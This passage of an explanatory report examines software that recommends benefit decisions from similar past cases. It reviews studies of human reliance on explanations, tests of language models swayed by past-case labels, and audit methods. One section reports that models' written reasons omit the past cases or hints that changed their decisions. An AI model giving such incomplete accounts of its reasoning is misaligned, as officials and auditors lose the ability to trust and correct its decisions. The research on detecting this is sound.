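A *label-inconsistent neighbour* is one whose recorded decision differs from the recommendation. For the recommended refusal of Q, these are C and E.

Case E is a useful warning, because the town granted the allowance to someone with a weaker claim than Q. Case C is harder to interpret, because the applicant needed an hour more but also had 100 euros more. If the town granted C's application under older, more generous rules, or because of a disability that Q does not have, then C is irrelevant to Q's application.

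A dissenting case therefore deserves most attention when its applicant's claim was no stronger than the current applicant's on any recorded fact, its decision would stand under the current rules, and the file contains no important difference that the case base omits. Software can check the first condition if the town specifies which direction of each fact favours a grant, as HYPO's designers did for trade secrets. An official has to check the other two.

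A warning for every case whose outcome differs from the recommendation would appear far too often. At the random error rate of 20 per cent used earlier, about two-thirds of deserving applicants would have at least one wrong refusal among their five neighbours. Officials would soon learn to ignore the warning. They also need to remember that a case whose outcome matches the recommendation can still be misleading, as A is.

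### Withholding a recommendation

The software could make no recommendation when the vote is close, for example when fewer than four of the five neighbours agree. The table shows the results of this rule for deserving applicants whose neighbours all deserved the allowance too, using the same two error rates as before.

| Result for deserving applicants | 20% wrongly refused at random | 60% wrongly refused through shared bias |
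|---|---|---|
| Software recommends a grant | 74% | 9% |
| Software makes no recommendation | 26% | 58% |
| Software recommends a refusal | 0.7% | 34% |
| Share of its recommendations that are wrong | 0.9% | 79% |

When errors are random, the rule cuts the share of deserving applicants for whom the software recommends a refusal from 6 per cent to 0.7 per cent, but officials have to decide roughly a quarter of these people's applications without a recommendation.

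With the shared bias, that proportion falls from 68 to 34 per cent, but the remaining recommendations are less reliable than before. Nearly four in five are wrong, and each has at least four supporting neighbours. Officials who know that the software makes no recommendation in doubtful cases might trust these recommendations more, so a town that introduces the rule still has to check the recorded decisions.

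Whether a vote is close also depends on how the software counts it. For Q, refusal gets 60 per cent of the vote if every case counts equally, and 77 per cent if the software weights votes by the inverse of distance. If a recommendation required three-quarters of the total, the software would make none under the first method and would recommend refusal under the second.

The distance limit suggested earlier addresses a different problem, applications with no close match among past cases. With a limit of, say, 1.0, the official handling the application for 30 hours of care would learn that the town has no comparable case, instead of receiving a recommendation to refuse. Both rules are needed because five neighbours can have the same outcome even when all of them are distant.

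When the software makes no recommendation, the official still needs information on which to base a decision. If the screen shows three refusals and two grants, a busy official may just count them. For Q, it would be more useful to show D and E, the strongest past case for each outcome, and ask the official to explain how the current application differs from both. This takes longer than accepting a recommendation, so managers would have to allow for it in their targets.

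### What should accompany each case

The facts and the outcome of a past case are not enough for an official to judge how much it should count. The display should also include:

- **The date of the decision.** The official can then see whether it came before a change in the rules.
- **The office that made it.** The official can then see whether several of the decisions came from the same place.
- **The legal basis.** A refusal for missing documents has little to do with how much care someone needs.
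- **The appeal status.** The display should distinguish "upheld", "overturned", "no appeal" and "not checked". For case A, this line would have prevented the mistake.
- **The number of similar cases left out, with their outcomes.** If the official sees only A and B, a line saying that the seven nearest cases include five others, three granted and two refused, removes the false impression of unanimity.

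The software should also mark outcomes that nobody has verified. Weerts and colleagues recommend a different colour for them, and suggest using colour or a filter to show how old each case is. Their example is fraud, where methods change over time, but the same idea would help when benefit rules change.

### Confidence, agreement and correct decisions

Experiments on explanations measure several things that are easy to confuse, including officials' confidence, their agreement with the software and the accuracy of their decisions. Suppose the software recommends refusing applicant Q an allowance and shows an official two similar past cases, A and B. The official feels sure and refuses Q, who was entitled to the allowance. Confidence and agreement are both high in this case, but the decision is wrong.

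*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured reliance by what people did. It defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Researchers can measure this only if they know the right answers and report separately on the cases where the system was wrong.

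People's impressions of a system are a poor measure of whether they can recognise its mistakes. An official who trusts an accurate system will make many good decisions even without this ability.

### Whether similar cases help people reject wrong advice

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed experiment on this point. Half of the 26 participants used census data to judge whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The other half read online biographies and chose the person's profession from five options.

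Participants first judged 16 items alone. They then judged the same items with a model's prediction, while thinking aloud. For eight items, they also saw how much each feature or word contributed to the prediction. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar items in the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

The researchers deliberately included many items that the model got wrong, so it was right on only 62.5 per cent of the items shown. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The results for right and wrong predictions are calculated from the detailed counts that Chen and colleagues published.

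| Task and model's prediction | Alone | With feature weights | With two similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, prediction right | 73 | 86 | 91 |
| Income, prediction wrong | 41 | 18 | 38 |
| Income, all items | 61.1 | 60.6 | 71.1 |
| Profession, prediction right | 68 | 89 | 85 |
| Profession, prediction wrong | 47 | 23 | 49 |
| Profession, all items | 60.0 | 64.4 | 71.2 |

With feature weights, people accepted more of the model's advice, whether it was right or wrong. With similar cases, they also accepted more of the correct advice, but when the advice was wrong they did about as well as they had alone. On both tasks, people shown similar cases did better than either the model or people working alone, which is rare in such experiments. They still got more than half of the items wrong when the model was wrong.

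The participants' comments suggest why the two kinds of explanation had different effects. In the profession task, the software highlighted words in the biography itself, and one participant complained that this made them "think less". With similar cases, people could read the new item first. They also learned from the comparison. One participant recognised a book club as a teaching activity after seeing a similar biography, and switched from "psychologist" to "teacher".

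Chen and colleagues had only 13 people per task, so their statistical analysis is exploratory, as they acknowledge. Many participants already worked with AI, and thinking aloud probably made them more careful than usual. The experiment also had no condition in which people saw the prediction without an explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) included such a condition and found that predictions tended to improve accuracy, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved it further. Some of the improvement in Chen and colleagues' experiment may therefore have come from the predictions alone.

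### One mistake or two

The same experiment offers some evidence on when a dissenting case is useful. Because participants saw the true answer for each similar case, they could tell whether the model had been wrong about it. Adding up the counts from both tasks gives the following numbers of correct answers:

| Model's record on the two similar cases | New prediction wrong | New prediction right |
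|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 9 of 33 | 87 of 93 |
| Right on one | 5 of 22 | 27 of 37 |
| Wrong on both | 20 of 23 | No such items |

Whenever the model had been wrong on both past cases, its new prediction was wrong too, and participants nearly always noticed. A single mistake was not a useful warning, because the new prediction was wrong in 37 per cent of those decisions, almost exactly the share across the whole experiment. Seeing one mistake did not help participants reject bad advice, but they rejected good advice 27 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent when the model had been right on both cases. These totals include repeated decisions by the same people, so they are only a rough guide.

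The town could copy this display by checking what its software would have recommended for each past case without that case's own vote. For both A and B, it would have recommended refusal, matching the record. The official would therefore see the most reassuring combination, even though A's record is wrong. The answers in the experiment were facts about people's incomes and professions, but the town would be comparing its software's recommendations with earlier decisions, which a model can reproduce perfectly even when they are mistaken.

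### Evidence against similar cases

Other experiments are less favourable. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) tested whether explanations helped people understand a model, recognise its uncertainty and trust it to the right degree. In one task, participants judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years; in the other, they identified the main type of tree in a forest. According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin found that examples were worse than feature-based explanations at producing appropriate reliance.

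The choice of examples may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues showed the two nearest cases regardless of outcome. They say that Wang and Yin's study deliberately looked for examples with different true outcomes. If every display contains both outcomes, people cannot use a split as a sign that a particular prediction is doubtful. That would be a reason against using the display with A and C. But the tasks and data also differed, so this is only one possible explanation.

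*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) used a task closer to administration. Its 288 participants each accepted or rejected eight loan applications. Some worked without AI, some saw only its prediction, and others also saw one of four kinds of explanation, including similar cases. The explanations that improved overall accuracy were counterfactuals, which show how an application would have to change to receive a different prediction. However, participants found them less understandable.

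When the software reported high confidence, people relied on it more and found the task less demanding. Cau and Spano also describe an earlier experiment on stock trading in which wrong recommendations given with high confidence misled people more when they were explained with examples than with features or rules. This is a good reason to be careful with a 5–0 vote, which an official will easily read as high confidence even if the past decisions share a bias.

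*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tried to repeat Chen and colleagues' comparison by giving the two tasks to 14 language models instead of people. On the income task, all 14 models' rankings of the three conditions correlated positively with the human ranking, in which similar cases came first, working alone second and feature weights last. For eight models, the 95 per cent interval was entirely above zero. With three conditions, a random ranking would correlate positively half the time. Fourteen positive results are more than one would expect from independent guesses, but models trained on similar text are not independent. The researchers say that such tests should complement user studies rather than replace them.

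### Displays that people find convincing

Several studies measured people's opinions of the displays instead of their decisions. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, showed 89 people predictions of whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit. Each person saw 12 predictions, about half of them wrong, without knowing which. The software explained the predictions with the nearest past case alone, that case with a table or text describing the similarities, or the nearest case for each outcome.

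Participants rated how informative and convincing each explanation was and whether they would trust the system in future. The display with both outcomes received the lowest ratings. It scored about 0.3 points out of five lower than the nearest case alone for convincingness and for trust. The table and the text did not score significantly higher than the nearest case alone. All four displays averaged above the middle of the scale.

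Gates and colleagues expected the nearest unlike neighbour to help people judge how far the other case applied, but they describe its effect as detrimental. Because the system was wrong about half the time, though, people who found it less convincing may have judged it more accurately. Gates and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Doyle and colleagues, in which opposing cases had little effect overall but were useful when people thought the recommendation was incorrect. The town should not drop the opposing case just because officials like the display less.

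Examples can also make mistakes look more acceptable. In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021), people in three studies judged a neural network's readings of handwritten digits, with or without similar examples from the training data. The examples did not change how people judged correct readings, but they made errors seem "less incorrect". *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports the same effect in two experiments with 349 people.

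People in this research still recognised the errors as errors, so the effect was on their impression and not necessarily on what they would have decided. The effect may also be harmless, since someone who sees several 9s that resemble a badly written 4 may understand how the network went wrong without accepting its answer. They can reject a wrong digit because they have a lifetime of practice at reading them. An official who sees A and B beside Q has less to rely on, and may find it hard to tell an understandable refusal from a correct one.

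The examples did not increase trust in the system as a whole. The researchers also varied the error rate from 3 to 60 per cent, and rates of about 3 per cent and above reduced trust.

### More typical examples

People find errors harder to recognise when they do not know the subject. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 English speakers a network's readings of familiar digits and of digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Each reading came with three similar examples. With the Kannada digits, participants took longer and had more difficulty telling correct readings from errors. New caseworkers may have similar trouble with past files, because they do not yet know which differences matter.

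Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tried to solve this by choosing different examples. They asked 98 people to judge 36 readings of Kannada digits, half of them wrong. One group saw the three nearest examples of the predicted digit. The other saw three typical examples, which were on average further from the new image but closer to the digit's standard form. The typical examples were meant to make it obvious when the network had mistaken one digit for another.

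| Measure | Nearest examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong readings (5 = correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right readings (5 = correct) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgements of the network's readings | 65% | 70% |
| Mistaken judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Average time per item | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

Typical examples helped people notice errors without making them doubt correct readings, and saved time. Both groups gave similar ratings for helpfulness, trust and satisfaction, which is another reason not to choose a display by user ratings. Every participant saw examples, all of which agreed with the network, so the experiment does not show whether opposing examples, or none, would have worked better.

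The method probably suits digits better than benefit decisions. A written 4 has a standard form, but towns refuse allowances for many different reasons. In the seven recorded cases, the median refusal has 13 hours of care and an income of 1,425 euros, while the median grant has 15 hours and 1,600 euros. Both have a single-person household. Q falls between the two on hours and income. The median refusal has the lower income, although a lower income is supposed to favour a grant.

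Showing typical cases instead of the nearest ones would also hide evidence about equal treatment. Typical refusals might help an official see that Q does not resemble them, but they would not show how the town treated the applicants most like Q.

### From experiments to casework

Most of these participants were students, technical staff or people recruited online. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Seven studies reported that their interventions improved appropriate reliance, five reported that they harmed it, and six reported no explicit effect. It is therefore unsafe to apply an average result to a particular office.

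Officials know more than novices, which should help them spot a misleading case. Chen and colleagues cite child welfare research by Cheng and Chouldechova in which less experienced caseworkers followed risk scores more closely, while senior ones checked more for themselves. But experience could also make an unlawful habit look normal, so an official who has refused many people like Q may find nothing odd about A, B and D.

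Time pressure is probably a greater problem. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would drop out, so that a support programme could help those at risk. The 283 participants in their analysis made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Most also saw explanations, which described how important different facts were but did not include similar cases.

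In 44.8 per cent of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. One explanation contained a hidden instruction as an attention test, and 87 per cent of the participants who were shown that explanation missed the instruction. In all of those cases, the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice. Across the study, such agreement cut the time participants took to make their final choice by almost half.

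Accuracy nevertheless rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent. People who decided within two seconds were right slightly more often than those who took longer, perhaps because they had easier items, so quick decisions are not always careless. But the AI itself was right on 11 of 15 items, or 73.3 per cent, so there is no sign that people and AI together did better than the AI alone.

This pattern would be dangerous for Q. If the official's first impression is to refuse and the software also recommends refusal, the official will probably spend little time on the list and may never notice E. The town could put a strong opposing case like E at the top of the screen, or ask the official to record a provisional decision before the recommendation appears. Spillner and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that made people think first, including asking for a provisional decision,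 reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked these designs less.

Results from image experiments are especially hard to apply to casework. Someone can compare a few digits in seconds, but comparing Q with five care files could take an hour. Officials would therefore see summaries, and whoever designs the summaries decides which differences are visible. The systems in these experiments were also wrong far more often than most offices would tolerate, 37.5 per cent of the time in Chen and colleagues' study and 50 per cent in Ford and Keane's 2025 study. When errors are rare, officials have less reason to look for them, so over-reliance could be worse in practice.

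The two trials with working staff described earlier do not show whether seeing similar past cases improves decisions. The Norwegian inspectors saw probabilities instead, and nobody measured whether similar cases helped Rabobank's fraud analysts make better decisions.

A town could run a better test with its own staff. The town would choose files that independent experts have already decided a second time, including some with wrong recommendations, and randomly assign the displays to officials working under their normal time limits. For each display, it would report how often officials followed correct recommendations, how often they followed wrong ones, and how long they took.

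For such a trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 60 to 50 per cent, the town would need about 385 decisions on wrong recommendations for each display, and more if each official decides several files. Chen and colleagues had 78 such decisions for each kind of explanation.

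## Testing a language model that reads past cases

In some systems, a language model reads the past cases before any official does. The software retrieves neighbours as before, but instead of counting their votes, it gives them to the language model with the written rules and the facts of the query case. The model then drafts a decision with a short reason, and an official accepts or changes it. For Q, the model would receive the town's rules on the allowance, Q's application and cases A to E.

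Nevada has built something similar for unemployment benefit appeals. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the tool compares a hearing transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision to the hearing official. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award submission by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, reports that the tool cut decision times by up to 75 per cent. That claim was premature, because in March 2026 The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* described the tool as still weeks from use. Its accuracy had been disappointing, and in tests on old appeals it had sometimes cited the wrong law.

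Under Nevada's contract with Google, state workers must find nine in ten of the tool's decisions to be correct for the tool to meet its target. The target is sensible, but meeting it would not show how past cases affect the decisions. If fewer than one in ten appeals were close calls, the tool could meet the target even if misleading past cases led it to the wrong decision in every one of those appeals.

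An official can check a kNN recommendation by recounting the votes of the similar past cases. A language model has no fixed rule for weighing the cases, so the official has only its written explanation.

### Reasons that leave out the past cases

A language model's written reason for a decision may not mention a past case that changed the decision. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Airbnb guest who wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that do not work, but not minor inconveniences. The language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six attempts when it saw no past cases.

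The researchers then added three past cases with much weaker claims, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. The model never approved the refund when these cases were labelled DENY, and approved it every time when the same cases were labelled APPROVE. Yao and colleagues print the model's reason for one of these approvals, which cites only the policy's rule on amenities, so an official who read it would not know that the labels had changed the decision.

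Other experiments have found the same problem on exam questions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes tests in which older models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, often chose an answer because of its position in the list but never mentioned the position in their explanations. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 newer models questions with misleading hints and examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint. In 55.4 per cent of these, the model's preliminary reasoning contained words related to the hint but its visible answer did not. In another 11.8 per cent, neither contained such words.

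The kind of hint most like a past decision was one that pointed to an earlier answer. With these hints, the preliminary reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not in 72.2 per cent of cases. Young searched for keywords and could have missed paraphrases, so the exact figures are uncertain. An agency that can store the preliminary reasoning should do so, but it cannot rely on finding every influence there.

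People also leave out influences when they explain their decisions. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated war crimes appeal. The judges were more lenient towards a sympathetic defendant, but none mentioned sympathy in their reasons. Sympathy had no detectable effect on GPT-4o's decisions. The model upheld the conviction about 22 percentage points less often when the precedent opposed it than when the precedent supported it, and it cited precedent in 99 per cent of its reasons.

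This is more reassuring. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome in every case, while judges did so in 52 per cent. But the precedents in the war crimes case were reasoned rulings on the disputed point of law, whereas a row in the town's table has an outcome without reasoning, and that outcome may be wrong.

### Changing the label or the facts

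Since the written reason is unreliable, Yao and colleagues measured the influence of past cases by changing them. They paraphrased nine public policies, including those of Airbnb, eBay, Apple and Southwest Airlines, and wrote 310 requests with the help of an AI assistant. They kept the 65 close calls, which DeepSeek approved in one, two or three of four attempts when given no past cases.

For each request they wrote three near-copies whose facts called for approval and three whose facts called for denial. They showed the model one set of three at a time, with every label set to APPROVE, with every label set to DENY, or without labels. This allowed them to separate two effects:

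$$L=\tfrac12\big[(p_a^{+}-p_a^{-})+(p_d^{+}-p_d^{-})\big],\qquad F=p_a^{0}-p_d^{0}$$

Here p is the percentage of decisions in which the model approves the new request. The subscript shows whether the facts of the past cases call for approval (a) or denial (d), and the superscript shows whether their labels are APPROVE (+), DENY (−) or absent (0). The *label effect*, L, is the change in p when the labels switch from DENY to APPROVE. The *facts contrast*, F, is the change in p when unlabeled cases whose facts call for approval replace unlabeled cases whose facts call for denial.

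DeepSeek's approval rates were as follows:

| Facts of the three past cases | Labelled APPROVE | Without labels | Labelled DENY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for approval | 40.0% | 34.6% | 6.4% |
| Call for denial | 76.7% | 58.5% | 32.1% |

The label effect was 39.1 points, the average of 33.6 and 44.6, and it was positive under all nine policies. The facts contrast was −23.8 points, so past cases that deserved approval made the model less likely to approve the new request.

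The two effects can reinforce each other. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved 51.5 per cent of the time. Three strong claims labelled DENY, as in wrongful refusals of deserving applicants, reduced this to 6.4 per cent, because both the labels and the facts worked against the new request. Even three strong claims correctly labelled APPROVE reduced approvals to 40.0 per cent. So even if a town corrected its records, its successful past applicants could still count against new ones.

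Warning the model about past decisions reduced the label effect but did not remove it. In a separate run, the effect was 39.0 points without a warning. It fell to 21.8 points when the instructions added that past decisions might be wrong and that decisions should follow the written criteria. Directly telling the model not to rely on recorded decisions reduced it only to 29.1 points. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering also reduced the effect, but it was still 37.5 points in that test, which used invented policies.

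### Differences between models

Yao and colleagues repeated the test on three Claude models from Anthropic and three GPT models from OpenAI. They also wrote a second set of near-copies that changed only the facts relevant to the rule that made the request a close call. The table gives the results in percentage points, with a dagger where the 95 per cent interval includes zero.

| Model | Label effect, first set | Label effect, second set | Facts contrast, first set | Facts contrast, second set |
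|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1† |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4† | −3.6† | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8† | +2.3† | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1† | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

Four of the seven models followed the labels. The other three, Opus, Terra and Sol, showed no detectable positive label effect, and Sol moved slightly away from the labels in the second set. Labels may still affect these models' decisions on individual requests, because opposite shifts offset each other in the average. In the second set, for example, APPROVE labels raised Opus's approvals for 11 requests and lowered them for 20.

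The facts contrast was negative in all six Claude and GPT models, with both sets. Hiding the recorded decisions would therefore not make past cases harmless, even for a model unaffected by labels.

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may pick out what the new request lacks compared with a strong past case, whether or not the rules require it. Or strong cases may raise the standard the model applies. In the hot-water example, DeepSeek was given cases of guests who had no water at all, and then described ten minutes of hot water as a minor inconvenience. Similarly, a model given the case of an applicant with 30 hours of care might rate Q's 14 hours as too few, though the rules set no minimum.

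The researchers looked for a difference between requests that people thought should succeed and those they thought should fail. DeepSeek's facts contrast was almost the same in both groups (−24.6 and −25.0 points), so the question remains open.

A shift can make the model's answer better or worse. Three people judged 40 of the requests using only the written policy and agreed on an answer for each, although the policy did not directly settle 35 of them. Compared with seeing no past cases, DeepSeek agreed with these answers 20.5 percentage points more often when the past cases' labels matched them and 18.6 points less often when the labels contradicted them.

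### Cases chosen by a search

In the main experiment, the researchers chose the past cases themselves. In another test, meant to imitate a working system, they stored all 780 near-copies and let a keyword search select three for each request. Reversing every stored label moved DeepSeek's decisions 24.9 points towards the wrong labels. The researchers detected no such shift for Opus or Sol.

This search was unrealistically easy because, for 61 of the 65 requests, it found only near-copies of the request. When the researchers removed each request's near-copies from the store, reversing the labels still moved DeepSeek's decisions by 15.6 points. This result is probably closer to what an agency would see, although the remaining cases were also written for the study.

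More surprisingly, the strongest models, Opus and Sol, agreed with the human answers on these requests less often when they were shown correctly labelled retrieved cases than when they had the rules alone. Agreement fell by 19.7 points for Opus and 15.4 for Sol, which had matched the human answers in 94.9 per cent of decisions without the cases.

The figures may not apply directly to public benefits. Most of the policies concern consumer refunds, warranties and claims, and only one, on relief from US tax penalties, belongs to a public authority. The requests were short fact sheets, without the letters and conflicting evidence of a real file. They were also close calls for DeepSeek in particular, so another model may have found many of them easy. The facts contrast had the same direction in seven models, which is stronger evidence than the size of any one effect.

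### Errors that point to the same wrong answer

A second study from November 2026, *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026), used tasks with known answers, so it could measure how much wrong labels reduced accuracy. It tested decision models, which pick the best of several listed answers for a text by giving each answer a probability. The tasks included sorting customer requests and legal clauses into categories. Before each decision, software retrieved similar labelled examples and added them to the model's input.

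With correct labels, the examples raised the accuracy of the main model, Jev 1.13, by 7.7 points. Bodner then gave 30 per cent of the stored examples a wrong but similar label, and accuracy fell by 7.0 points, nearly all of the gain. Six other models lost 12.6 points on average, and four of them did worse with the mislabelled examples than with none.

Bodner also took 1,057 items for which Jev saw three correct examples and changed one to three of those examples. Giving them wrong labels lowered accuracy by 13.1 points more than deleting them, because a wrong label removes evidence for the right answer and adds evidence for another. When the wrong labels were all the same, accuracy was on average 13.2 points lower than when they differed. The other six models showed the same effect on public data, though it was smaller, from 2.8 to 10.1 points.

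The care allowance has only two outcomes, so the wrong labels on deserving applicants' cases are all "refused" rather than spread over several wrong outcomes. Bodner did not test two options separately, and the penalty might be smaller there, but there is other evidence that unanimous errors are dangerous. In *In-Context Fixation* (2026), six language models were given eight examples that all had the same label. On new items for which that label was wrong, no model's accuracy exceeded 12 per cent, compared with 51 to 86 per cent when the labels were shuffled. One model's accuracy was 42 per cent when seven of the eight examples had the wrong label, and zero when all eight did.

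An agency should therefore withhold a doubtful case from the model until someone has checked it. Leaving the check to software is less promising, since dropping the examples whose labels conflicted with Jev's output did not improve accuracy. Checking a random tenth of the labels recovered only 0.7 of the 7.0 points of lost accuracy, about as much as expected from correcting a tenth of the errors.

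### A swap test for an agency

An agency can adapt Yao and colleagues' design to its own model, rules and case base. For the town, the test would have five steps:

1. The town runs recent applications through the model repeatedly without past cases and keeps those that it grants between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. Four attempts are too few. When Yao and colleagues made 34 more for each request, only 24 of their 65 stayed in that range. An application that the model would grant one time in ten has a 34 per cent chance of passing a four-attempt check, but only about 4 per cent with 20 attempts.
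2. For each close call, staff write three near-copies that clearly deserve the allowance and three that clearly do not. One copy of Q's application might need 30 hours of care and another only two. Caseworkers who do not know the intended answers then decide each copy from the rules.
3. The town shows the model each set of copies marked as granted, marked as refused and without a decision, and calculates the label effect and the facts contrast. It also looks at individual applications, because opposite shifts can cancel out. Yao and colleagues made 2,730 decisions for each Claude and GPT model, which is manageable for a town.
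4. The town repeats the test with cases that its own software retrieves from a copy of the case base. It first reverses all the recorded decisions, then turns only some grants into refusals, to imitate a shared bias. It can also compare the model with a plain kNN vote on the same neighbours, as *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) does. If the two always agree, the language model may be doing little more than counting.
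5. The town runs the whole test again whenever the model changes. A newer version of Jev lost 3.7 points more to wrong labels than the old one on the same items, and the label effect in Opus was 33.7 points lower than in Haiku, a smaller model in the same family.

The town may want some label effect. Its rules set no threshold, so earlier decisions are some of the best evidence of how officials weigh care against income, and a model that ignored them might treat similar applicants differently. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Chen and Zhang in which past decisions were a better guide than general rules in most of the communities examined. The town needs a model that follows sound past decisions but not unsound ones, which neither L nor F measures alone.

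The town could test whether past cases improve the model's drafts by having it draft decisions with and without them, on files that experts have decided again. If the drafts are better without past cases, the town can still retrieve similar ones for the official, but show them only after the model has finished its draft.

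## Auditing recommendations through the case base

Q's list of neighbours shows three refusals and two grants, but it doesn't show how often votes are this close or whether one office made all three refusals. An audit can show both because it examines many recommendations together.

An audit of the town's software would have four steps. The auditor first freezes the case base and the similarity measure so that nobody can change them during the audit. The auditor then runs past applications through the software again, measures how often similar cases received different decisions, and has experts decide a sample of cases again.

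### Replaying past recommendations

An auditor needs the case base as it was when the software made its recommendation, because it may have changed since. If the town has corrected case A in the meantime, replaying Q's application produces a grant, although the software originally recommended a refusal. The town should therefore log every addition and correction with its date, so that an auditor can restore the case base for any given day.

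The auditor can then run two replays. The first uses the case base as it was and should reproduce every recommendation in the log. If one comes out differently, somebody may have changed a setting without recording it, or the software may have broken a tie at random. Cases C and G, for example, are equally far from B.

The second replay uses the corrected case base. If an applicant's recommendation changes, as Q's does, the town should look at that file again. The removal test described earlier examines one recommendation at a time, while this replay finds everyone affected by a known error.

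An auditor can also rerun a parametric model if the town has kept the old weights, the cut-off and each applicant's facts. But correcting case A would mean refitting the weights, which could slightly change every score, and it would be hard to tell whose refusal had depended on A. If officials had set the scorecard's points by hand, correcting A would change nothing.

| Design | What the town must keep for a replay | What the auditor can read directly |
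|---|---|---|
| kNN on the recorded facts | Dated versions of the case base, the similarity measure, k and the rule for ties | Votes and distances |
| Parametric model | Dated versions of the weights and cut-off, and each applicant's facts | With a simple formula, the effect of each fact on every applicant |
| kNN on a neural representation | The case base, the original texts and the exact version of the network | Votes |
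| Language model that reads past cases | The model version, the instructions, the retrieved cases in their order, and the draft | The draft and its stated reason |

With a language model, the auditor has to replay each application several times, as in the swap test described earlier.

*System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) proposes 56 criteria for formal audits and treats record keeping and reproducibility as requirements for a transparent system. The employment agency in Barcelona met neither requirement for its searches. According to Galdón-Clavell, it kept no record of the search terms its analysts chose, and the platform's supplier did not disclose how it matched and ranked candidates.

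### Differences between offices, periods and groups

If the auditor's third step only counts how often each case's nearest neighbours received the opposite decision, strict offices will look more consistent than they are. Two cases picked at random will have different outcomes 50 per cent of the time in an office that grants half of its applications, but only 18 per cent of the time in an office that grants one in ten.

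A better method is to pair each case with its closest match from the same office and its closest match from another office. If outcomes differ in 10 per cent of the pairs within offices but in 25 per cent of equally close pairs between offices, they seem to depend partly on where people apply. The auditor can compare periods in the same way.

Averages can hide differences between groups. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell found no statistically detectable difference between men's and women's overall results. For jobs with mid-range salaries, however, the share of women who reached the shortlist was 0.786 times the share of men. US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, while EU law has no such threshold. The gender gap in shortlisting narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of a single year would have been a poor guide to the others.

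The lowest ratio in the audit, 0.295, was for non-binary candidates, but it is based on only 285 records. An auditor who compares enough small groups will find some large differences by chance, so a surprising result is worth checking on data from another period.

The fourth step is the blind second decision by experts described earlier. The sample should include cases with unanimous neighbours as well as close votes. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 recommendations came from close votes and 800 from clear ones. The experts examine 100 of each and find 30 errors among the close votes and five among the clear ones. This suggests about 60 errors in the first group and 40 in the second, or 10 per cent overall. An auditor who looked only at close votes would miss two-fifths of the errors.

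The last two steps work equally well with a parametric model, provided the town has kept its past decisions. A readable formula makes it much easier to check how much each factor matters. The town's scorecard shows that living alone is worth five points, as much as 500 euros of monthly income. To learn how much living alone matters under kNN, the auditor has to run many invented applicants through the software, and the answer may differ from one applicant to the next.

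### Situation testing

Situation testing looks for discrimination by comparing each refused member of a group with similar people inside and outside that group. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) gives a formula that can be written as

$$\Delta(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k^{\text{out}}(i)}y_j-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k^{\text{in}}(i)}y_j$$

Here i is the refused applicant, and y is 1 for a grant and 0 for a refusal. The first sum covers the k most similar people outside the group and the second covers the k most similar people within it. A large positive difference means similar people outside the group had their applications granted more often than those within it.

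Suppose the town has refused the allowance to R, who has a migration background. Four of the five most similar applicants without a migration background received it, compared with one of the five most similar applicants with a migration background. The difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, or 60 percentage points.

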